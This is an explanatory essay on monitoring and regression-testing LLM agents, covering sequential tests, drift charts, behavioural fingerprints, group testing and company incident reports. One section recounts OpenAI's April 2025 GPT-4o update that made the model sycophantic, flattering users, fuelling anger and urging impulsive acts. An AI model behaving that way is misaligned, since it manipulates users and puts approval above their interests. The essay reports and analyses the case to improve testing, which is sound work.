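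Twenty passes in a row are enough to pass the agent, and five failures in a row are enough to fail it. The test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 102 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. An agent between the two rates takes longer, averaging about 80 runs at worst. Bhardwaj gives averages of 52 and 34 runs for this example, but the formula in the AgentAssay report gives 54, not 34.

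Wald's test ends with a verdict, whereas a deployed agent may pass today and change tomorrow. For continuous monitoring, the owner can use Wald's score in a CUSUM chart, in place of the weekly shortfalls described earlier:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + λ_t)

Here λ_t is the contribution of run t, and the owner raises an alert when S reaches a limit h. S can't fall below zero, so a long period of good behaviour can't hide a later decline. If the scoring uses the agent's true pass rate before the change, false alarms for an unchanged agent are at least e^h runs apart on average.

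For the lookup rate, a run with a lookup adds −0.203 to the chart's running total and a run without one adds 2.303. A limit of 6.9 allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 runs on average. If the lookup rate falls to 80%, the chart detects it after a little over 20 runs, because skipped lookups were rare before. The chart depends on the assumed rates, so if the agent was doing lookups in 96% of accepted runs and the baseline showed 98% by chance, false alarms will be more frequent than the owner planned.

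Most sequential tests for changes in data raise an alarm at any change, including harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead raise one only if a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance ε. They estimate the old error rate from labelled cases and compute an upper confidence bound U for it. As new cases arrive, they compute a lower bound L_t for the new error rate, and they raise an alarm when

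L_t > U + ε

Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound, L_t, holds at all sample sizes at once. If the error rate never rises beyond the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below the chosen level, no matter how often the owner checks. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance, and Podkopaev and Ramdas show on simulated data that checking it after every new case eventually produces far more false alarms than intended. Unlike Wald's test, their method doesn't require a known distribution of errors, only a maximum size for each error.

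In experiments on image classifiers, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was given digits with three kinds of distortion. Only shifting and distorting the digits' position consistently triggered an alarm, although to a person this is arguably the least serious of the three. A second network was given images with three levels of fog, and only the heaviest consistently triggered an alarm. In both cases, the test mostly raised no alarm when the change in the data didn't hurt accuracy.

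Using this method on the refund agent requires labelling each run as right or wrong. Code can check the refund limit immediately. The method also allows late labels, so a complaint that needs an employee's judgement may be labelled days later. Skipped lookups that cause no mistake would not trigger an alarm. If the owner replaces U + ε with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 20%, the same procedure tests a specification instead of comparing with a baseline.

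The method can be slow to detect a late change in the agent because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the agent makes errors in 2% of its first 1,000 monitored runs and in 20% afterwards, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average doesn't pass 7% until 385 runs after the change, even before any allowance for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every run and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. But this weakens the guarantee. At a level of 5%, false alarms are only guaranteed to be at least 20 runs apart on average, so an owner who wants 1,000 runs between them has to set the level at 0.1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops the approach further and shows that it detects larger rises in errors sooner.

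### Behavioural fingerprints

Another way to avoid 20 separate tests is to combine the measures into one. AgentAssay converts each trace into a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers. They describe how often the agent used each tool and each type of action, the length and structure of the run, the length and complexity of the final output, errors and recoveries, and cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs:

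T² = (n_b n_c / (n_b + n_c)) (f_b − f_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f_b − f_c)

Here n_b and n_c are the numbers of baseline and current runs, f_b and f_c are their average fingerprints, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

For example, the number of tool calls and the cost of a run might have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose that after an update, the average number of calls falls by 0.3 standard deviations and the average cost rises by 0.3. With 50 runs before the update and 50 after, neither change is significant alone. Tested together, they give a T² of 45, far above the 5% limit of about 6.2, because runs with fewer calls normally cost less. If both averages had risen by 0.3 standard deviations, T² would have been only 2.4.

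In this example, however, Bhardwaj's version of the test would not detect the change. Before testing, it combines the features into uncorrelated components and keeps only enough of them to account for 95% of the variation. Here a single component, in which calls and cost rise together, is enough, so the test discards the one combination that changed. Extra features also raise the limit that T² must exceed, from about 6.2 with two features to about 29 with 14 when there are 50 runs on each side. This contradicts Bhardwaj's claim that fingerprints always give more power per run. Because a fingerprint contains no tool arguments, it would also miss the 53-dollar refund.

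### AgentAssay's reported results

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 trials with five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4) in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code). The trials cost $227, and 5,250 of them only recorded how much the models' runs varied. Trials averaged between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model, which is very few for an agent that works in several steps. A second experiment, on four of the models, compared five ways of checking for a regression.

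| Method | Runs per check | Cost per check | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Pass/fail, Wald's test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Wald's test and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with a budget based on measured variation | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The report's headline result, 86% for fingerprints against 0% for pass/fail tests, doesn't show that fingerprints catch regressions, because Bhardwaj didn't introduce any. Every model passed every time in all three scenarios, so there was no decline for the pass/fail tests to detect, and 0% was the correct result. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

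The report also never states which sets of runs the fingerprint test compared. If they came from different models, the test detected real differences, though these were probably easy to detect. If they came from the same unchanged agent, 86% is the false-alarm rate. A real difference in fingerprints doesn't show harm either, because T² is just as large when an agent becomes cheaper as when it becomes more expensive. tianpan.co's *Non-Deterministic CI for Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the two percentages as results "on the same regressions", which is an easy mistake to make from the abstract.

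The saving of 78% in trials has a similar explanation. When every run passes, the score in Wald's test moves by the same amount each time, so it always reaches the limit after the same number of runs. This is why the average was 22 runs with a standard deviation of zero, and why the saving was almost identical in every scenario. For an agent with some failures, the saving would be smaller, about half in the worked example above. The full system's 100% saving is harder to accept because, according to the report, finding a regression in a new version requires running that version.

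AgentAssay also reports inconsistent numbers. The fingerprint result is 86% in the results table but 79% in a figure, and the full system's result is 94% in one place and 98% in another. Bhardwaj describes 25 independent repetitions for each of ten model-scenario pairs. At 100 runs per repetition, the fixed-size method alone would have needed 25,000 runs, more than three times the study's total, so either the repetitions reused runs or the word "trial" has more than one meaning. The paper is a single-author technical report, and these problems suggest that nobody has checked it closely. Its three verdicts are still worth adopting because they rest on standard statistics rather than the experiments.

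### Testing groups of related cases

An overall rate can hide a serious decline in a small part of the traffic. Suppose a tenth of the refund agent's customers have discount codes, and its accuracy falls from 98% to 80% for them alone. The overall rate then falls only to 96.2%, and detecting that takes about 1,800 runs on each side. If the owner tests discount requests separately, 62 runs on each side are enough.

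Often the owner doesn't know in advance which group to watch. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose a way to form groups automatically and choose which to test first. They used a software-repair agent and 500 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. From each run's log they computed ten features, such as the share of steps the agent spent testing its repair. A search procedure then sorted the problems into groups of 5 to 19, favouring groups whose members had similar features and mostly the same outcome, success or failure, before the change.

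Unlike Bhardwaj, they used real changes, two to the model and two to the instructions.

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Groups with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New rules for submitting a repair | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for giving commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

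In three of the four cases, the agent solved more problems overall but did worse on some groups. An owner who looked only at the total would have approved the first change without knowing that failures had increased in a quarter of the groups.

Some of those groups had probably not got worse. Muse and colleagues label a group as regressed if its failures rise by even one, with no test of significance. The way they form groups makes such a rise likely. If the agent solved all ten problems in a group before the change, the group's result can only stay the same or get worse. If the same agent has a 95% chance of solving each problem again, the chance of at least one new failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. They set the temperature to zero to limit randomness, but the outputs of hosted models vary even then.

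To save runs, CASPER tries only one to four problems from each group on the new version. It uses the results and logs to predict which groups have regressed, then tests those more fully first. Muse and colleagues report that this finds regressed groups sooner than a random order does, on all four changes and at every budget they tried. But random order is a weak baseline, and the labels used to measure success count chance declines as regressions. One of the ten features used for prediction measures whether the agent edited the same files as the known correct repair, so an owner with no reference answers would need a substitute.

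Sorting requests by hand into discount orders, late requests and expensive items is probably a better start for the refund agent, because the owner can choose the groups before seeing any results. The correction for many measures also applies to groups. A second run of the old version would show how many groups get worse by chance.

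## Whether passing a specification can hide a harmful change

Even with unlimited runs, a specification test can't reveal a change in something it doesn't measure. This is the main reason people give for keeping a baseline as well. The argument, which Kindlmann makes informally, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People want things from an agent that they haven't written down.
2. An agent can therefore get worse while passing every specification test.
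3. People can see such a change as a difference from earlier behaviour before they can recognise it as a failure.
4. So specification tests alone are not enough, and a baseline comparison adds something they lack.

In one of Kindlmann's examples, an agent's output still has the required format after an upgrade, but the model now fills optional fields with invented content. In another, a judge model still rates the replies as good enough although the agent has stopped mentioning an important caveat. Suppose the refund agent stops telling customers that the money takes five days to arrive. No rule requires the agent to say this, so every trace passes, and two days later customers write in to ask where their money is.

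If harmful changes can pass every test, the tests are insufficient, whatever the reason. The claim about seeing differences early is needed to show that a saved record would catch the changes the tests miss, not to show that the tests are insufficient.

A harmful change can pass because the specification omits a requirement, because no test checks a written requirement, or because the test covers too few kinds of request. The choice of remedy depends on which of these happened. Only a missing requirement shows that people want more than they write down.

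### Two objections

The shop can add a rule to its specification once it knows about the missing sentence, as it can with insults. But somebody has to notice the omission first, which they might do by comparing the agent with its baseline, reading traces, or listening to complaints.

The other objection is that a difference is not necessarily harmful. Owners update agents to change them, so a comparison after an update will report differences they wanted. If nearly all the alerts are harmless, people will stop reading them.

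*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that avoids most of these alerts. The tests run again whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Testers compare the results with earlier ones using the original oracles, so they look for new factual errors or weaker refusals and ignore altered wording. But they can't find changes that the original oracles don't cover, and finding those changes was the reason for wanting a baseline.

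Kindlmann partly accepts both objections. He wouldn't baseline everything, because that "creates noisy maintenance", and he wouldn't rely on a baseline alone for a hard safety rule, such as never deleting a user's account.

### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

Researchers argued over whether a difference is a harm well before agents were common. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. Some of their results for GPT-4 in the revised paper were:

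| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers correctly classified as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of the surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Survey questions on which the model gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied to the first version of the paper, which tested only prime numbers. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version could really do the task, so the apparent loss of ability was a change in the model's guess. They distinguish capability, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, from behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. They concluded that the paper showed only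 a change in behaviour.

The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's score still fell steeply. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where about 95% of composites have such a factor. A model that answered "prime" unless a number was even or divisible by 5 would score about 84% on the revised set. This doesn't prove that the March version worked that way, but Chen and colleagues record that it identified 16450 as even and failed to identify 4323 as divisible by 3.

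The results on code depend heavily on what the specification requires. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only. It had become much worse when judged on its whole output, but the programs themselves had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a change can break a product, and that it is little comfort that the model still has the ability under a different prompt. Changes in behaviour are what matter to an agent's owner, who has a fixed prompt and real customers.

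Some of the changes were neither better nor worse. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey opinions between March and June, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% between two runs of the same version. The change was much larger than chance variation, but nothing about the new opinions makes them a failure. Zou told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving.

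### GPT-4o and the rule without a test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of what went wrong.

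The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's evaluations before the launch generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

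This case supports the claim that a harmful change can pass every test. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment test for it. The case fits the first objection quite well because OpenAI needed to test a rule it already had.

It is less clear that a baseline would have helped, because the A/B test already compared the new version with the old one. The test measured approval, which can rise when a model becomes more agreeable. The expert testers noticed a change in tone and style but didn't identify it as sycophancy, which suggests that people could see a difference before they could recognize it as a failure.

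Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch, and it doesn't mention in its account how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

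OpenAI didn't run the two checks side by side, so any claim about which would have caught the problem is an inference. A specification test would have needed to cover more than flattery. It could have used requests in which a user states a false belief, announces a rash plan or rages about a friend, with a judge model checking whether the reply goes along with the user. Some requests should also have included stored memories of the user, because OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse.

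A baseline comparison could have used the same requests and measured how often each version agreed with the user. Somebody would first have had to choose agreement as a feature to track, and that person could have written the specification test instead. A general measure of text similarity would also have flagged the update, but it would probably flag any update meant to change a model's personality.

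OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B test results look good.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

The objection that a difference is not a harm is much weaker when nobody meant to change the agent's behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three server faults that made its Claude models' replies worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic didn't compare baseline-drift monitoring with specification testing, so the last two columns of the table are inferences about checks that could have caught each fault.

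| Fault | Extent | Possible specification test | Possible baseline comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers meant for very long inputs received short requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Check in the routing logs that short requests go to the standard servers | Scores on saved requests, separately for each type of server |
| Replies contained stray tokens, such as Thai characters in English text | A small subset of users over about a week | Scan every reply for characters the request doesn't explain | Rate of unusual characters in live traffic, against the week before |
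| A compiler fault could remove the most probable token from consideration | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models | Check that the fast calculation picks the same top token as an exact one | Token probabilities on fixed prompts, before and after each release |

Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When it does, a test that checks only the final answer passes a run that went wrong in the middle. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to read.

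The routing fault was especially hard to see in averages. Even if every request misrouted at first had failed, the overall pass rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. But an affected user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the same people were affected repeatedly. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted.

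In a case study that Muse and colleagues discuss, Ma and colleagues recommend tracking groups of related cases, because single cases are too fine-grained and overall scores too coarse. For the routing fault, the useful groups are types of server. Grouping only by topic would have mixed good and bad servers in every group.

Tests would have needed equally specific coverage to catch the compiler fault, because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and even turning on debugging tools could change it. Comparing the fast calculation with the exact one on an idle test server might well have shown no difference.

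The stray Thai characters are good evidence that people have requirements they don't write down. Few people would think to write a rule against such characters in advance, though nobody would dispute it afterwards. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before deployment, so an unwritten requirement quickly became an ordinary test. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the production servers, where they can detect faults like the routing error.

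### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users had complained since early March that it was getting worse, but at first neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three separate changes. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline.

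On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium reasoning had produced slightly less intelligent results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted this trade-off, then reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

No check had missed anything here. A baseline comparison would have reported a difference that Anthropic already knew about and had approved. A specification test could have blocked the change only if the company had set a minimum quality beforehand and kept to that minimum when it saw the shorter waits. Anthropic did not know its users' preferences, and even the usage data was ambiguous, since most users kept the medium setting after the company had made the alternative easier to find.

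On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but a bug made it delete older reasoning at every later turn as well. The agent gradually lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

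The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

A specification test could probably have caught this fault with very few runs, because it occurred at every turn. A tester would start a session, move the clock forward an hour, send three messages and check that the agent still had its recent reasoning at the third. However, an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so a test with that change switched on could have passed.

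A baseline of saved requests could have caught the fault only if it included a session with an idle hour. Freezing the date, which is otherwise good practice, would have hidden the fault, because a session can't become idle if its clock never moves. Deleting the reasoning also forced the servers to reprocess text they would normally have kept in a cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A weekly comparison of costs in live resumed sessions might therefore have revealed the problem, although that is also an inference.

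On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

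That experiment compared two versions of the agent, but the evaluations still scored each version's work. The earlier tests therefore lacked coverage, and a different kind of check might not have helped. Comparing the wording of replies would have been useless, because the instruction was meant to shorten every reply, and that difference would have hidden the unintended one. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations or runs it used. With enough evaluations, one may show a 3% drop by chance, though the same drop on two models makes that less likely.

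Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes these instructions. It also plans a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable.

### Higher costs and stranger words

The companies' accounts start from complaints, so they can't show how often tests miss a change that nobody complains about. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes directly by keeping the model fixed and running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on 50 programming tasks, twice each.

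The agent solved 26.0% of tasks in both version 0.1.4 and version 0.1.5, which were released a day apart. But the average number of tokens per task rose 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6. (Elsewhere the paper gives the increase in tokens as 139%, which doesn't match these counts.) The new version rewrote the agent's search tools and changed how it presented tool outputs to the model. Both changes had passed the project's automated tests. There were more than 300 of these, but none measured cost or ran the agent on representative tasks.

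The increase in token use is the clearest support for the whole argument. Owners pay for tokens, so the increase was harmful unless it brought some benefit, and a comparison with the previous release shows it immediately. A specification test could also have caught it, for example by setting a limit of 250,000 tokens per task. But the obvious way to choose that limit is to look at what the agent used before, so for costs, even the better specification depends on a record of past use.

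A later increase in token use is harder to interpret. From version 0.2.3 to 0.3.0, token use rose by 131%, while the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33%. Some owners would gladly pay for that improvement. But with only 100 runs per release, a difference between two releases is uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the improvement may not be real. For the same reason, quality may have changed modestly between the earlier two releases, even though both solved 26.0% of tasks.

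OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less clearly harmful change, in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation had flagged the change. OpenAI counted the words because people had already noticed a change: users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher had come across the creatures and asked colleagues to check.

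A routine comparison of word frequencies could have found the habit of mentioning goblins on its own, but it would have listed many other words too. OpenAI says a single mention could be harmless or even charming, and the numbers did not alarm it at first.

The habit came from training OpenAI's models for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for this personality favoured answers that mentioned such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The habit then spread to responses without that personality, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training data.

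A difference can be useful evidence even when it is harmless, because the process that spread the habit of mentioning goblins could have spread a worse one. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which showed the habit too, and the company added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding agent.

### A comparison that missed a fault

A systematic comparison can also fail to find a change. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex was performing worse, although OpenAI saw no immediate sign of this in its own use or its main product measures. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team then reran evaluations on every release of the command-line program from version 0.40 onwards and on each type of hardware.

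The team found several small problems but no single large fault that would explain a consistent decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Results declined when the agent repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and a bug made replies switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also compared the exact tokens sent to the model over several months and found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, but further analysis showed that these didn't affect performance.

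Fitch, an outside developer, later found a fault that this investigation had missed. He writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that version 0.43 introduced the fault on 1 October 2025, and that OpenAI fixed it only after he reported it on 8 January 2026. The agent runs other programs on the user's computer, and the fault changed some of the settings those programs received. He says it appeared only in the released version and on computers with certain settings, and produced no obvious error message.

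The team had tested releases from before and after version 0.43, so it had the right versions to compare, but its test computers presumably didn't have the settings that triggered the fault. A harmful change can therefore show up early as a difference between versions only under conditions that somebody has chosen to test, and the same is true of a failure.

### How far a better specification helps

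It is easy to write a specification test for most of these faults in hindsight. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way to write more of these tests in advance, for companies that build on a rented model and can't control when its provider updates it.

The company writes a production contract, a list of requirements with measurable thresholds. It then groups its tests by the kind of risk they address and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the thresholds and holds back the update for review if any score falls short. In one example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, produce correctly formatted output every time, and never fail a security check.

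Chishti and colleagues argue that "detection alone is not governance". After an alert, the company still has to decide which changes matter, how much change it can tolerate and what to do when the limit is exceeded. This is a fair criticism of using a drift score without a plan for acting on it. But it doesn't refute the argument for baselines, because their own tests also cover only failures that somebody anticipated. They admit that they have no principled way to judge whether a set of tests covers enough.

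Their evidence is also thin. They wrote 25 prompts, entered them by hand into the web interface for seven Claude models, and ran each prompt three to five times. Results varied most between models on tasks requiring structured output, while those for database and login functions stayed stable. They take this as a sign that testing by risk category reveals problems that an overall score would miss. That is plausible, but the paper reports no overall scores to compare, and most of its comparisons are between different models, not between one model before and after a silent update.

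The one possible sign of a silent change was that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest the provider had changed something. But in other cases they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation could explain this failure.

They set their thresholds by intuition and list better calibration as an open problem. A record of earlier runs would help with calibration by showing the assistant's normal pass rate.

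## When the specification or the saved record is wrong

Keeping a baseline makes sense if the behaviour people accepted was good and they still want it. But reviewers may have approved the traces without reading them, or read them and missed a fault, as they did with the refund agent's discount customers. The traces may also have been right in March but wrong by June because the shop changed its policy.

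### How a baseline protects a fault

The discount fault affected 7% of the refund agent's runs in March. If the shop tolerates a change of 3 percentage points, the fault can spread to 10% of runs without triggering an alert, but a repair that cuts it to 3% triggers one. That alert at least leads someone to read the traces. If the release software blocks any version that differs too much from the baseline, the danger is greater because the repair never reaches customers.

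*TOGA* (2021), a paper on generating test oracles, illustrates the problem with a stack, a pile of items whose "pop" function should remove the top one. In the example, pop does nothing. A tool that records current behaviour finds an item still on the stack after pop runs, so it writes a test that requires the stack not to be empty, which passes until somebody repairs pop.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens when a language model writes the tests. They took 145 past changes to three Python projects and planted small faults in the code, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed. The model wrote its tests from the faulty code, without access to the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of its tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct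 code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Existing tools would have discarded these fault-revealing tests, because they keep only tests that pass on the code being tested.

After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-protecting tests still passed only on the faulty code. When Charoosaei and colleagues combined many faults in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected 14% to 30% of them, partly because the researchers had planted only faults those tests had missed. The faults were artificial and nobody reviewed the generated tests, so the study shows only the risk of recording behaviour without reviewing it.

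### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline stays the same until someone approves a new one. A rolling baseline updates automatically from recent runs, so it can't go out of date, but it also includes any slow decline in those runs. Suppose the refund agent's lookup rate falls by one point a week, the tolerance is three points, and the shop handles enough requests to measure each week's rate almost exactly.

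| Week | Lookup rate | Points below the frozen baseline | Points below last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 94% | 4 (alert) | 1 |
| 18 | 80% | 18 (alert) | 1 |

The frozen baseline raises an alert in week 4. A baseline renewed every week never does, even though the agent ends up skipping the lookup in a fifth of its runs. A longer window helps. If the baseline is the average of the last w weeks and the rate falls by s points a week, then once the fall has lasted w weeks the current rate lies below the average by

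gap = s × (w + 1) / 2

If the score falls one point a week, a five-week window gives a gap of exactly 3 points, which does not trigger an alert. A six-week window triggers one in week 5. If the score falls half a point a week, no window shorter than 12 weeks triggers an alert.

In practice the weekly rates are estimates, so chance will sometimes push a weekly gap above the tolerance. With 500 runs a week and a rate near 90%, this happens in about 15% of weeks. But an owner who investigates will find the agent has hardly changed since last week, and may well dismiss the alert as a false alarm.

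A baseline can also roll unintentionally. tianpan.co recommends scoring each new version on a fixed set of requests and requiring the total to stay within, say, 2% of the version in production. Each release then becomes the baseline for the next, so ten successive releases that each lose 2% would all pass, leaving about 82% (0.98^10) of the original score.

The frozen baseline does badly when the shop changes its mind. In March the agent escalated 19% of requests: every order older than 30 days (a tenth of the total) and a tenth of the rest. In June the shop extends the refund period to 60 days and updates the agent's instructions. If six in ten of the older orders fall within the new period, the agent now escalates

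0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 10% = 13.6%

This is 5.4 points below the March rate, so the frozen baseline triggers an alert every week even though the agent is doing what the shop wants. A baseline updated weekly triggers one alert in June and then adjusts to the new rate.

The permanent alert is a nuisance, and a new fault can also make it stop. Suppose that in August the agent develops a fault and escalates 15.6% of the orders within the new period instead of 10%. The fault cancels out the effect of the policy change, so the overall rate returns to 19% and the alert stops.

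A frozen baseline is better than a weekly comparison for detecting slow declines, as long as somebody renews it whenever the shop changes what it wants. The weekly comparison is still worth running too, since it shows when a sudden change began.

### How programmers renew their snapshots

Snapshot tests in ordinary programming offer some evidence on how people maintain frozen baselines. A snapshot test works like a characterization test, except that the testing tool saves the expected output, such as the code of a web page. When the test fails, the developer either fixes the program or updates the snapshot. In Jest, a popular JavaScript testing tool, updating takes a single command.

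Developers use that command often. Fujita, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Use of Snapshot Testing*, found that 8.2% of commits (recorded sets of changes) updated snapshot files. A developer who redesigns a page on purpose has to update its snapshot, so this figure doesn't show carelessness.

Members of the same group later surveyed developers for *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) and received 60 usable answers to 1,159 invitations. Seventeen respondents (28.3%) found the results hard to review, and ten (16.7%) said it was easy to ignore real problems or update a snapshot by accident. One wrote that large snapshots end up "ignored or updated without thought". Ten respondents also named easy updating as an advantage, but the same ease lets developers approve snapshots without reading them.

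The 2026 study also supports snapshots. Fujita and colleagues planted small faults in 51 projects and counted how many the tests caught. In the median project, snapshot tests alone caught 9.5% of the faults, other tests alone caught 9.9%, and both kinds caught another 12.4%. But every test had to pass before the faults were planted, so the experiment measured how well snapshots catch new faults. Faults already stored in the snapshots couldn't lower their score.

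*Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice* (Cruz, 2024) reviews 50 articles and other documents by practitioners. In 14 of them, practitioners complained that snapshot tests are fragile, and in several they warned that developers update failing tests without understanding why they failed, which can hide a regression. Cruz also examined 21,910 automated test runs from 260 open-source projects. Of these runs, 6,402 failed, and snapshot tests caused 1,129 of the failures, which is 18% of failed runs and 5% of all runs. Cruz reports only the 5% figure and finds it surprisingly low for such a fragile kind of test.

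Cruz suggests that developers may deal with failed snapshots on their own computers before sharing the code. The logs don't show whether they repair the problem carefully or update the snapshot by reflex. None of these studies observed how long developers looked at a change before approving it, so the evidence for approval without review is only testimony. An owner can collect better evidence from their own team by counting, as tianpan.co suggests, the snapshots regenerated in the past 90 days without a meaningful comment explaining why.

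### Outdated rules and changing criteria

A specification can go out of date in the same way. If nobody edits the tests after the shop extends its refund period, the updated agent fails for refunding a customer after 45 days, and an agent still running on the old instructions passes. A live check that enforces the old limit would block correct refunds. But somebody can find "30 days" in a written rule and change the number, whereas the 500 saved traces contain the old limit only in how the agent treated late orders.

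If a judge model applies the rule, revising the text may not change its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Each conversation and response was graded against a criterion and then against its reverse, so the verdict should have reversed every time. It reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma as the judge and 32.2% with LLaMA. A fairly small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor reversals despite a manual check. Still, after revising a rule, an owner should test the judge on traces whose correct verdict has changed, such as one with a refund after 45 days.

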